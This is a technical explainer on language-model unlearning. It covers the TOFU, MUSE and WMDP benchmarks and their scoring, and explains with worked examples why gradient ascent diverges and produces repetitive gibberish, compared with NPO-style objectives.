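# Gradient ascent, negative preference optimization and SimNPO in language-model unlearning

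## What unlearning tries to do and how it is scored

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer reflects a chosen part of its training data, without retraining it from scratch. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots, the unwanted part might be a private person's details, a copyrighted book, or technical knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. The field began with privacy rules such as the European "right to be forgotten", and its early experiments mostly concerned image models. Interest later spread to language models, which are far too expensive to retrain after every deletion request.

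Many unlearning methods lower the probability that the model gives to the unwanted text. Gradient ascent does this most directly and tends to wreck the model. Negative preference optimization (NPO) and its variant SimNPO also lower this probability, but their updates weaken as forgetting proceeds. Comparing these methods requires a precise definition of their goal, and researchers use two.

### From next-token probabilities to an unlearning objective

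A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along an answer $a$ gives the probability of the whole answer to a question $q$:

$$P(a\mid q)=\prod_{i=1}^{|a|}P(a_i\mid q,a_{<i})$$

Here $|a|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $a_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before the $i$-th. Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make the cross-entropy loss small. This loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

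$$\ell=-\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i=1}^{|a|}\log P(a_i\mid q,a_{<i})$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11. If the probability is 0.1, the loss is about 2.3, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Undoing the logarithm gives $e^{-\ell}=P(a\mid q)^{1/|a|}$, a typical per-token probability that can be compared fairly between long and short answers. Several of the scores below use it.

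An unlearning experiment needs a forget set, the text or question-answer pairs whose influence should go, and usually a retain set, text on which the model should behave as before. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, the paper that introduced SimNPO, write the general problem as a sum of two losses:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_f}\left[\ell_f(y\mid x;\theta)\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_r}\left[\ell_r(y\mid x;\theta)\right]$$

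In this formula, $\theta$ is the set of weights, $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is a response. $\mathcal{D}_f$ is the forget set, $\mathcal{D}_r$ is the retain set, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the examples in each. The retaining loss $\ell_r$ is typically cross-entropy, so minimizing it helps the model keep its performance on the retain set. The coefficient $\lambda\geq 0$ sets the weight of this loss relative to the forgetting loss $\ell_f$. If $\lambda$ is zero, nothing in the objective protects the rest of the model. The methods differ mainly in $\ell_f$. Gradient ascent uses cross-entropy with the sign reversed, so minimizing it makes the model worse at predicting the forget set. Adding the retaining loss gives GradDiff.

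### Matching a model that never saw the text, or removing a capability

For privacy and copyright, the usual goal is the model that would have resulted if the forget set had never been in the training data. Building that model directly gives the retrained model, and researchers treat it as the gold standard wherever they can afford to build it. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, put the requirement in one line: for any measurement $m$ and any body of text $\mathcal{D}$,

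$$m(f_{\text{unlearn}},\mathcal{D})\approx m(f_{\text{retrain}},\mathcal{D})$$

A model that was never trained on text about a certain person can still guess at an answer to a question about them, and it assigns articles about them about the same probability as other articles of the same kind. If an unlearned model gives those articles an abnormally low probability, it has over-unlearned, and the anomaly shows that the articles were once in the training data. Lee and colleagues give the example of a patient whose record a hospital removes from a diagnostic model. An outsider who can detect that the record was there learns that the patient probably has the disease.

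Unlearning hazardous knowledge has a different goal. A developer who wants a model to be useless for making a pathogen more dangerous does not care which documents taught it the relevant virology. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes the task as unlearning a whole distribution of knowledge from limited samples, and *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes the target as a domain rather than a list of documents or identities. No retrained model exists for comparison. Building one would require finding every passage in the pre-training data that contributed to the capability and then repeating the pre-training, and the resulting model might still assemble some of the knowledge from harmless sources.

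When the aim is to match a retrained model, unlearning goes too far if it makes an answer less probable than it would be in that model. But when the aim is to remove a capability, a hazardous answer can hardly be too improbable, and the only concern is damage to the model's other abilities. Researchers disagree about how far this makes it acceptable for a model to answer hazardous questions with nonsense.

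Most of the evidence comes from three benchmarks, TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) chose them for *OpenUnlearning*, a shared software framework for unlearning experiments, because they were the most cited and most used. *K-Bench* (2026) criticizes all three for evaluating the model through a single output channel, but still describes them as dominant. TOFU and MUSE test how closely the unlearned model matches a retrained one, and WMDP tests whether a capability has been removed.

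### TOFU: invented authors

*TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning; Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is meant to imitate the case of a private individual who appears in one Wikipedia article and asks for removal. GPT-4 wrote 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors, for a total of 4,000 pairs, or about 150,000 tokens by Lee and colleagues' count.

The authors had to be new to the model, because a model that could guess the answers from its earlier training data would spoil the measurement. In a trial run with 50 authors and a loose prompt, GPT-4 produced predictable details. It gave most of the authors birth years between 1970 and 1980, chose August disproportionately often as the birth month, and often used words like "echoes" and "whispers" in book titles. For the final version, the researchers fixed attributes such as birthplace, birth year, genre and the parents'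 occupations in advance, and took title words from a list of real books.

No existing model knows these authors, so the experimenters first teach them to it by fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model. After five passes over the data, Llama-2-7B answers most of the questions correctly. The task is then to remove 2, 10 or 20 authors, which is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data and 40, 200 or 400 questions. The retrained model takes little compute to produce, because the experimenters only need to fine-tune the same base model on the remaining authors. The survey *SoK* (2025) notes that MUSE has a similar pipeline, while WMDP has no such teaching step. The design loses some realism because the content to forget entered the model in a short burst at the end of its training. A result on TOFU may therefore not carry over to facts that the model learned during pre-training.

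Besides questions about the forget and retain authors, the benchmark has questions about real authors and world facts. These two sets show how far the damage from unlearning spreads, first to similar material and then to unrelated knowledge. Maini and colleagues take three measurements on each set.

*Probability* is the per-token probability of the correct answer, $P(a\mid q)^{1/|a|}$. For questions about real authors and world facts, it is instead the probability of the correct answer divided by the summed probabilities of all the listed choices.

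*ROUGE-L* measures the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed, and TOFU reports the share of the reference that this sequence covers. ROUGE is easy to compute but crude, since a model can raise its score by repeating parts of the reference unrelated to the fact being tested. To test how much this matters, Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models on the TOFU facts in various formats and 30 without them, then checked how often a model that knew the facts scored higher than one that did not. ROUGE reached an AUC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, so the two groups' scores overlapped considerably.

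The *truth ratio* compares wrong answers with the right one. Fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data, and so the formula uses a paraphrase $c$ of the correct answer, together with five answers $w_1,\dots,w_5$ that keep the template but get the fact wrong. If $p(a)$ stands for the per-token probability $P(a\mid q)^{1/|a|}$, the truth ratio is the average of $p$ over the wrong answers, divided by its value for the paraphrase:

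$$R_{\text{truth}}=\frac{p(w_1)+p(w_2)+p(w_3)+p(w_4)+p(w_5)}{5\,p(c)}$$

One TOFU question asks which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. The genre is historical fiction in the paraphrased correct answer and romance in one of the wrong answers. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that every answer is ten tokens long and that the model gives the correct paraphrase a total probability of $10^{-3}$ and each wrong answer $10^{-5}$. The per-token probabilities are then $10^{-0.3}\approx 0.50$ and $10^{-0.5}\approx 0.32$, and the truth ratio is $0.32/0.50\approx 0.63$. The correct paraphrase is a hundred times as likely as each wrong answer, but after the correction for length the ratio is not very far below 1. If unlearning lowers the probability of the correct paraphrase to $10^{-5}$, the ratio becomes exactly 1 and all the answers are equally likely. At $10^{-7}$, the ratio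 rises to about 1.58. The correct paraphrase is then less likely than the wrong answers, and there is no reason to expect that from a model that was never trained on text about Montenegro.

The truth ratio is relative, so it doesn't measure whether the model can still write coherently. A model that assigns the same very low probability to all six answers also scores 1.

*Forget quality* turns these ratios into a comparison with the retrained model. The experimenters compute the truth ratio for every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the retrained one, and get two distributions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then takes the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative curves:

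$$D=\sup_{r}\left|F_{\text{unlearn}}(r)-F_{\text{retrain}}(r)\right|$$

where $F(r)$ is the share of questions with a truth ratio of at most $r$. Forget quality is the p-value of this test: the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A value near 1 means that the test cannot tell the models apart, and the usual threshold is 0.05, below which the test counts them as different. For the fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, before any unlearning of the 10% forget set, Maini and colleagues report a p-value of about $2\times10^{-19}$. They chose a test of whole distributions over a comparison of means because two models can agree on average and still behave differently from question to question. They also rejected raw probability as the quantity to compare, since two models that never saw the forget set can give it different probabilities merely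 because their training began from different random seeds.

The p-value depends on the number of questions. With 40 questions, the curves have to be about 0.30 apart before the p-value drops below 0.05, but with 400 questions a gap of about 0.10 is enough. The same forget quality on the 1% and 10% tasks therefore does not mean the curves are equally close. A high p-value means only that the test did not detect a difference in this one statistic.

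*Model utility* covers everything the model should keep. It combines the three measurements on the three sets other than the forget set, which makes nine numbers. For the truth ratio, where lower is better on material the model should know, the benchmark uses $\max(0,1-R_{\text{truth}})$. The nine numbers $m_1,\dots,m_9$ enter a harmonic mean:

$$\text{Model utility}=\frac{9}{\sum_{j=1}^{9}1/m_j}$$

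A single low score pulls a harmonic mean down sharply. With eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.72 but the harmonic mean is 0.30. A method that causes one ability to collapse therefore gets a low overall score even if it does well on the others.

### MUSE: news articles and Harry Potter

TOFU's text is small, artificial and all in question-answer form. MUSE (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation) uses long, real texts that owners might ask a company to remove. One half uses BBC news articles collected after August 2023, split at random into forget, retain and holdout sets. The other half uses the Harry Potter novels as the forget set and pages from a fan wiki as the retain set, so a good method has to remove the books without removing general knowledge about them. The holdout sets contain similar text that the model never sees in training, and they are needed to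 calculate the privacy score.

The retrained model is clean only if its base model was not trained on the text. The experimenters therefore used Llama-2-7B for the news, because it was released before the articles, and ICLM-7B for the books, because its pre-training data did not include the novels. They fine-tuned each base model on the forget and retain sets together to get the starting model for unlearning, and on the retain set alone to get the retrained model.

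The paper gives two sizes for the books corpus, 3.3 million tokens in its comparison with TOFU and 1.1 million in both of its descriptions of the corpus. The smaller figure is almost certainly right. The larger one is the size of an enlarged news set, which the researchers collected to test larger removal requests; the standard news forget set has 0.8 million tokens. The paper's claim that its forget corpus is 22 times larger than TOFU's is therefore true of the enlarged news set but not of the books, which are about seven times larger.

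MUSE checks six properties. Three concern the data's owner: the model should not reproduce the text verbatim, retain knowledge of its content, or show that it was trained on it. The other three concern the company that runs the model, which wants the model to stay useful and wants unlearning to work when removal requests are large or arrive one after another.

*VerbMem*, for verbatim memorization, tests recitation. The experimenters give the model $f$ the first $l$ tokens of a passage $x$ and compare its continuation with the real one:

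$$\text{VerbMem}(f,\mathcal{D}_f)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_f|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_f}\text{ROUGE}\left(f(x_{[:l]}),\,x_{[l+1:]}\right)$$

*KnowMem*, for knowledge memorization, tests content with question-answer pairs. GPT-4 wrote the questions from excerpts of the text, and the researchers discarded any pair whose answer did not appear word for word in its excerpt. The score is the ROUGE overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer, averaged over all the pairs.

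MUSE reports both scores on a scale from 0 to 100. An unlearned model should score close to the retrained model, which never saw the forget set but still scores above 0 because its guesses share some words with the true text. On the news articles, the retrained model has a VerbMem of 20.8 and a KnowMem of 33.1, against 58.4 and 63.9 for the model trained on them. A method that brings both scores to 0 has removed more than the model learned from the forget set. MUSE measures utility as KnowMem on the retain set, where a higher score is better. To test large and repeated requests, it tracks this utility as the forget set grows from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens, and over four successive requests of 0.8 million tokens each.

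*PrivLeak*, for privacy leakage, measures whether an outsider could tell that the forget set was once in the training data. The outsider runs a membership inference attack, a test that exploits the fact that models usually find their training text less surprising than new text. MUSE uses an attack named Min-K% Prob, which looks only at the least probable tokens of each passage. An AUC, the same kind of separation score that Dorna and colleagues used on ROUGE, summarizes how well the attack distinguishes forget text from holdout text. PrivLeak compares this with the AUC for the retrained model:

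$$\text{PrivLeak}=\frac{\text{AUC}(f_{\text{unlearn}})-\text{AUC}(f_{\text{retrain}})}{\text{AUC}(f_{\text{retrain}})}$$

MUSE reverses the scale used in most work on such attacks, where an AUC near 1 means that the model leaks its training text. In MUSE, the AUC is in effect the chance that a forget passage scores as less familiar than a holdout passage. Before unlearning, the model's AUC on the news data is close to 0, because nearly all the forget articles score as more familiar. The retrained model's AUC is 0.47, close to chance, so PrivLeak before unlearning is about $(0-0.47)/0.47=-100\%$. If every forget article scores as less familiar than every holdout article, the AUC is 1 and PrivLeak is about $+113\%$. Large negative values mean too little unlearning and large positive values mean over-unlearning. Lee and colleagues accept anything between −5% and 5%.

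PrivLeak is the only MUSE score that directly penalizes a method for lowering the forget set's likelihood too far. A model can also score well by chance, because a PrivLeak that goes from −100% to +113% during unlearning has to pass through zero, the ideal value, regardless of how well the model works otherwise.

### WMDP: hazardous knowledge

Li and colleagues had academics and technical consultants write the 3,668 multiple-choice questions in WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), at a cost of more than $200,000. The questions cover biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. To avoid publishing dangerous information, the writers asked about knowledge that leads up to it, is closely related to it or forms a component of it. Domain experts then removed questions that still looked sensitive. The researchers supply text for unlearning only in biology and cybersecurity, because they doubted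 that unlearning chemistry would improve safety enough to justify the damage to general ability.

The unlearning method trains on a forget set of raw documents, never on the questions. For biology, these documents are the PubMed papers from which the writers drew their questions. For cybersecurity, they are passages from GitHub that another language model had rated as highly relevant to offensive hacking. A method succeeds only if forgetting the documents carries over to the questions. This is harder than in TOFU, where the questions used for unlearning and for testing come from the same pairs.

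The score is accuracy on four-option multiple-choice questions, where the model's answer is whichever of the letters A to D it gives the highest probability. The target is 25%, the accuracy expected from random guessing. A score far below 25% would be suspicious, since a model can only avoid correct answers systematically if something in it still distinguishes them from wrong ones. Zephyr-7B, one of the models in the original experiments, starts at 63.7% on biology but only 44.0% on cybersecurity, so reaching the target takes a drop of about 39 points in biology and 19 in cybersecurity.

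A model that can no longer produce coherent language and always picks the same letter also scores around 25%. The benchmark therefore pairs WMDP accuracy with accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, which should stay the same after unlearning. Li and colleagues look separately at the MMLU subjects closest to the hazardous ones, such as virology and computer security, because an imprecise method damages those first. They also use MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades the model's replies in short conversations. MT-Bench matters for methods that lower the probability of text, because a model can pick one letter out of four without being able to write a coherent sentence.

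WMDP accuracy is an indirect measure of how dangerous a model is. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge a malicious user would need, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its facts into a working plan. They also found that accuracy on WMDP-Bio was similar to accuracy on a private set of more hazardous biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This supports using the public questions to measure what a model will answer when asked directly, but it does not show whether further training would bring the knowledge back.

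## Why gradient ascent diverges and produces gibberish

The gradient of the loss is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and ordinary training moves the weights a small distance the opposite way. Gradient ascent instead takes a batch from the forget set, computes the gradient, multiplies it by a learning rate, adds the result to the weights, and repeats with the next batch. *Second-Order Information Matters* (2024) credits Jang and colleagues (2022) with the first study of this approach for language models.

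In *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023), Yao and colleagues gave three reasons for choosing gradient ascent. First, it needs only examples of what the model should not write, whereas training on human preferences also needs good answers. Second, it takes about as much compute as fine-tuning, while methods that use second derivatives of the loss take too much for large models. Third, although ascent had a reputation for coarseness, they argued that a large language model has enough capacity to tolerate an operation that would be too disruptive for a small classifier.

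### Running training backwards

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual rationale for gradient ascent. The original model learned from both the forget set and the retain set, so raising the loss on the forget set should roughly undo that part of the training and leave a model that learned only from the retain set.

Gradient ascent would exactly reverse training only if training had taken infinitely small steps down one fixed loss and ascent took equally small steps up the same loss. But that loss covers all the training data, so the reversal would erase everything the model had learned. Ascent on the forget set alone increases a different loss and follows a different path. Real training also takes finite steps on random batches, and the optimizer carries momentum from one step to the next, so the result depends on the order of the updates, which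 ascent does not reproduce. Nothing in the loss marks the starting weights, so even a run that retraced the path would pass them and keep climbing.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, turn the objection into a rule that fine-tuning should avoid any gradient that reverses an earlier round of training. They state this rule as a definition, so it isn't evidence by itself, but they also ran a comparison on TOFU. They trained models on the retain loss plus or minus a weighted forget loss, where the minus sign produces gradient ascent. At every weight they tried, the models trained with the minus sign lost more utility and moved further from the original than those trained with the plus sign. The training was otherwise the same, so the greater damage comes from the sign.

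### A push that grows as forgetting succeeds

Written as a quantity to minimize, the gradient-ascent loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to the response $y$. Since cross-entropy has no upper limit, this loss has no lower one, and the optimizer has nowhere to arrive.

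The speed of the descent follows from the gradient for a single token. A language model computes a score for every token $v$ in its vocabulary, called a logit and written $z_v$, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities: $p_v=e^{z_v}/\sum_u e^{z_u}$. If $y$ is the correct token, differentiating $\log p_y$ gives

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_y}=1-p_y,\qquad \frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_v}=-p_v\quad(v\neq y)$$

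If the logits were the trainable parameters, one step with learning rate $\eta$ would lower the correct token's logit by $\eta(1-p_y)$ and raise the logit of every other token $v$ by $\eta p_v$. The factor $1-p_y$ grows from 0.02 at $p_y=0.98$ to 0.99 at $p_y=0.01$. Ordinary training has the same factor with the opposite sign, so its updates shrink as the model learns the token. Under ascent, the updates are small while the correct token is still likely and approach full size as its probability falls toward zero. The gradient vanishes only at $p_y=1$, and ascent moves away from that point.

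Suppose the model has four tokens to choose from when answering the TOFU question about Carmen Montenegro's genre. The table shows how made-up starting probabilities change when $\eta=2$.

| Step | "historical" (correct) | "romance" | "crime" | "poetry" | $1-p_y$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
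| 4 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.055 | 0.024 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.046 | 0.019 | 0.88 | 2.10 |
| 6 | 0.005 | 0.978 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 5.30 |
| 8 | 0.000002 | 0.9997 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 1.00 | 13.22 |

The probability of the correct token takes four steps to fall from 0.90 to 0.47 and only two more to reach 0.005. By then the model has effectively forgotten the answer, but the updates are at their largest. Each further step lowers the correct token's logit and raises that of "romance" by almost 2 each, so the correct token's probability shrinks by a factor of about 55 per step for as long as training continues.

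Most experiments use AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient. This scales up small gradients and so removes much of the slow start, but it doesn't correct the imbalance within a batch. A forgotten token contributes up to fifty times as much as one that the model still predicts with 98% confidence, so most of the update goes into text that no longer needs unlearning.

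A similar imbalance weakens GradDiff. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) points out that when the forget and retain gradients differ greatly in size, the larger one determines the direction of the update. The model already predicts the retain set well at the start, so the retain gradient is small at first, while the forget gradient only grows.

### Linear divergence and growing weights

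Zhang and colleagues prove how fast ascent moves away from the original in a much simpler model, logistic regression with two classes. The probability of class 1 for an input vector $x$ is $1/(1+e^{-\langle x,\theta\rangle})$, so the model has one score per input, the inner product $\langle x,\theta\rangle$. The forget set has $n_f$ inputs, which form the rows of a matrix $X$. The theorem assumes that:

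- the inputs have at least as many dimensions as there are forget examples, and no input is a combination of the others;
- the lengths of the inputs lie between two positive constants, and the starting weights are not too large;
- any two inputs are nearly at right angles, with $|\langle x_i,x_j\rangle|\leq C_0/n_f$.

Then there are positive constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ such that, after $t$ steps of gradient ascent,

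$$C_1\,\frac{\eta t}{\sqrt{n_f}}\;\leq\;\left\|\theta^{(t)}-\theta_{\text{init}}\right\|_{X^\top X}\;\leq\;C_2\,\frac{\eta t}{\sqrt{n_f}}$$

The distance in the middle equals $\|X(\theta^{(t)}-\theta_{\text{init}})\|$, which combines the changes in the model's scores on all the forget examples. It is bounded above and below by linear functions of the number of steps $t$. The assumed limits on the inputs and starting weights keep the initial probabilities away from 1, so the factor $1-p$ stays between a positive constant and 1 from the first step. The assumed near-right angles keep the updates for different examples from cancelling each other. Because the scores are on a logarithmic scale, linear growth in the distance means the probabilities shrink exponentially. For NPO, the same theorem gives a distance that grows only logarithmically with $t$.

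Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Forgetting*, look at what happens inside a network with several layers. They study feedforward networks, which also make up a large part of every transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Their argument starts from the logits. As ascent moves the probability from the correct token $y$ to some wrong token $j$, the gradient on the logits tends to a vector with an entry of size 1 at each of these two tokens, so it never fades. The loss on a token can be written as

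$$-\log p_y=\log\sum_v e^{z_v-z_y}\;\leq\;\log V+\max_v\,(z_v-z_y)$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. A loss that grows without limit therefore needs a gap between logits that grows without limit. The last layer computes the logits as $z=Wa$, where $a$ is the output of the layer before it. If $a$ stays bounded, the weights $W$ have to grow without bound. If $a$ does not stay bounded, the gradient on $W$ grows without bound along some sequence of steps, because this gradient is the product of the logit gradient and $a$. A further theorem carries the instability back to earlier layers.

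Garg and colleagues then tested real language models, training them with GradDiff and LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Weights and gradients in the feedforward layers grew excessively even with the retain term. They grew much less in the attention layers, which pass information between tokens.

Neither theorem proves that a language model will collapse. Zhang and colleagues' result is about how far the model moves on the forget examples. If all its inputs were at right angles, the model could move any distance on those examples without changing its predictions elsewhere, so the harm to other abilities must come from something this setting leaves out. Garg and colleagues' result assumes that the loss goes to infinity, and they acknowledge that real training stops after a finite number of steps. Transformers also normalize their activations before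 the output layer, and can raise the loss a long way by turning these activations towards wrong tokens before any weight has to become large.

In Zhang and colleagues' run on the 5% TOFU task, gradient ascent drives model utility to zero even though each weight changes very little. Training lasts about 60 steps with AdamW and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. AdamW moves a weight by roughly the learning rate per step, so by a rough calculation no weight can change by much more than 0.0006 in total, which is small compared with most weights in a 7-billion-parameter model. Small changes to billions of weights, all raising the same loss, are evidently enough to ruin the output long before any weight becomes very large. The theorems do explain why the process has no natural end. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern on newer Llama models: the gap in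 log-probability between the correct token and its strongest competitor falls towards minus infinity, and utility collapses within tens of steps.

### Where the removed probability goes

After gradient ascent, models often produce text that is not an answer at all, whereas the effect in the table alone would produce a confident, coherent but wrong answer, "romance". Maini and colleagues asked an unlearned Llama-2-7B about the future career of Raven Marais, one of TOFU's invented authors, and it replied: "With a successful Marais Marauders series behind running running running..." This model had been trained for two epochs (passes over the forget set) with ascent plus a KL term, a penalty meant to keep its predictions on the retain set close to the original ones. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, a Llama 3.2 1B model trained with plain ascent answered a question about the professions of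 an author's parents by repeating the word "always" to the end. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares the gibberish from several methods and describes severely repeated tokens as typical of gradient ascent.

Part of the explanation is that probabilities must add up to 1, so whatever the correct token loses, other tokens gain. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call the resulting pattern the squeezing effect. They prove that a single ascent step in a multi-class logistic regression model lowers the probability of the suppressed token and raises the probability of the most likely other token. The rest of the pattern isn't guaranteed, but likely tokens tend to gain and unlikely tokens tend to lose, and both effects tend to be stronger when the distribution has a sharp peak or when the suppressed token is already improbable.

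The toy example follows this pattern. The probability of "crime" first rises from 0.020 to 0.055, then falls to 0.0002 as "romance" takes nearly all the probability. Squeezing is worst when the token being pushed down is already improbable, and gradient ascent spends most of its time pushing down such tokens. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) analyses the effect in a simplified network and also describes probability moving from the less likely options to the more likely ones.

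Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones. During training, the log-probability of every type of response they tracked fell, including the preferred ones. The lost probability went to the model's most likely token at each position. The log-probability of the text formed by these tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs. Ren and Sutherland suggest that such peaked predictions make repeated phrases more likely, because the model keeps choosing the same few tokens. DPO is gentler than pure ascent and includes a positive term, so these numbers don't apply directly to ascent, but the negative half of DPO's update works in the same way.

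On TOFU, *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* sampled whole answers from the original model, sorted them by likelihood, and tracked how their probabilities changed during gradient ascent. Early in the run, probability moved from the target answer to the other high-likelihood answers, which were mostly rephrasings of it. Later, the probability of those answers collapsed as well. A model under ascent may therefore give the forgotten fact in different words before it stops making sense.

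Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call a similar sequence a "probability seesaw" in *ReLearn*. They examined the five most probable next tokens in models unlearned with a variant of gradient ascent that also trained on the retain set and updated only selected weights. When the original model had several plausible candidates, suppressing the first promoted the next, and suppressing that one left probability on unrelated tokens. When the original model had a single dominant candidate, unlearning left a flatter distribution over random tokens.

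The gradient can produce both the flatter distribution and the squeezing effect, although the two seem contradictory. The logits of two competing tokens $a$ and $b$ move apart by $\eta(p_a-p_b)$ per step. If one competitor has a probability of 7% and the next 2%, the first soon dominates. If the remaining probability is spread over thousands of tokens, the gaps between them grow slowly, and the distribution flattens before any token dominates. The text that models finally produce suggests that their distributions end up peaked. When Xu and colleagues tested ascent variants on TOFU, the answers to forget-set questions were meaningless but highly predictable, as repeated words are. The answers had a perplexity of about 2.9 for all variants, against 17 for the original model (lower means more predictable), and GPT-4o rated their fluency barely above 1 on a scale from 1 to 5.

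Squeezing doesn't fully explain the gibberish. It moves probability to the most likely alternative token, and "always" was surely never a likely answer to a question about someone's parents. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) also lists repeated rare tokens among the outputs of unlearned models. For a model to give an absurd answer instead of a plausible wrong one, updates made for one context have to interfere with predictions in another.

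### Why unrelated questions suffer

A language model has no separate weights for each fact. Ren and Sutherland give a formula for how one update on an input $x_u$ changes the predictions on another input $x_o$:

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x_o)\approx-\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x_o)\,\mathcal{K}(x_o,x_u)\,\mathcal{G}(x_u)$$

$\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits on $x_u$. The matrix $\mathcal{K}$ measures how much the logits on both inputs depend on the same weights, and $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. When $\mathcal{K}$ is large, an update on $x_u$ also changes the model's predictions on the other input. Ren and Sutherland demonstrate this with handwritten digits. Teaching a network that one image shows a 4 also raises its probability of "4" for similar-looking images of other digits, such as 9s. Ascent reverses the sign of $\mathcal{G}$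 but does not change $\mathcal{K}$, so forgetting spreads to the same inputs that learning would.

This predicts that damage will be worst on material that resembles the forget set, which can be tested with TOFU's three other question sets. When Maini and colleagues unlearned 5% of the invented authors with GradDiff, ROUGE fell sharply on both the forgotten and the retained invented authors, less on real authors, and hardly at all on world facts. In other runs this order disappeared, and the models produced gibberish on all four sets after only two epochs, even with access to retain data. Having 7 billion parameters did not protect these models, although Yao and colleagues had hoped that a model's size would absorb the disruption.

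Zhang and colleagues reproduced this combination of successful forgetting and spreading damage in a small synthetic experiment with 200 forget examples, 1,000 retain examples and one set of 128 trainable weights. Within 1,200 steps, gradient ascent brought the model very close to the retrained model on the forget examples. On the retain examples, it kept drifting away from the retrained model, even though the researchers had chosen a learning rate at which ascent would stay stable.

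The same sharing may account for the strange words. In the output layer, each token $v$ has its own weight vector $w_v$, and its logit is the inner product $\langle w_v,h\rangle$ with the activation vector $h$ for the current context. One ascent step changes the vectors as follows:

$$w_y\leftarrow w_y-\eta(1-p_y)\,h,\qquad w_v\leftarrow w_v+\eta\,p_v\,h\quad(v\neq y)$$

In a different context with activation $h'$, the logit of $v$ then rises by $\eta p_v\langle h,h'\rangle$. If activations in different contexts have a component in common, these changes add up over the whole forget set. Every word in the forgotten answers becomes less likely in every context, including words such as "the", "in" and "writes" that any sentence needs. Words that rarely occur in these answers become more likely. After enough steps, one of them could be the most likely word in nearly every context. Since each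 generated word becomes part of the context for the next, the model would then repeat that word indefinitely. This is an inference from the gradient, and the experiments above did not trace how the model came to output "always" or "running". It is consistent with Huang and colleagues' definition of collapse, under which a model gives one output a probability near 1 in almost all contexts.

### Stopping early

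The simplest remedy is to stop training before the model collapses, but it is hard to choose when to stop. According to *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025), gradient ascent often works on small forget sets, and practitioners typically limit it to a few epochs.

The useful window for stopping is short. In the toy example, if a retrained model would give the correct token a probability of 0.1, only step 5 comes close. The probability is 0.47 at step 4 and 0.005 at step 6. Tokens also reach their windows at different times. With the same learning rate, a token that starts at 0.98 instead of 0.90 takes roughly a dozen more steps. By then the probability of the token that started at 0.90 is almost zero, so no single stopping point suits both.

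On TOFU's 1% task, Zhang and colleagues found that the forget quality of gradient ascent peaked at the sixth gradient step and then fell drastically. The best stopping time varied from case to case, and they found no recognizable pattern.

A developer would also need a signal for when to stop. Measuring forget quality requires a model retrained without the forget set, and anyone who had one could use it instead of unlearning. Performance on the retain set is easier to monitor but gives little warning. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) measures how the gradient at each unlearning step affects performance on different data. Under gradient ascent, the harm to retained data was similar in size and timing to the intended harm to the forget set, and the worst came between steps 20 and 40. Later steps had almost no effect, which could look like a recovery on a chart of damage per step,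 but the damage is cumulative and these steps repaired none of it.

On the larger TOFU tasks, even stopping gradient ascent at its peak would not have been enough. When Zhang and colleagues removed 5% or 10% of the authors, forget quality peaked below the 0.05 threshold and then fell to a tiny fraction of that peak.

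## Negative preference optimization: a forgetting loss bounded from below

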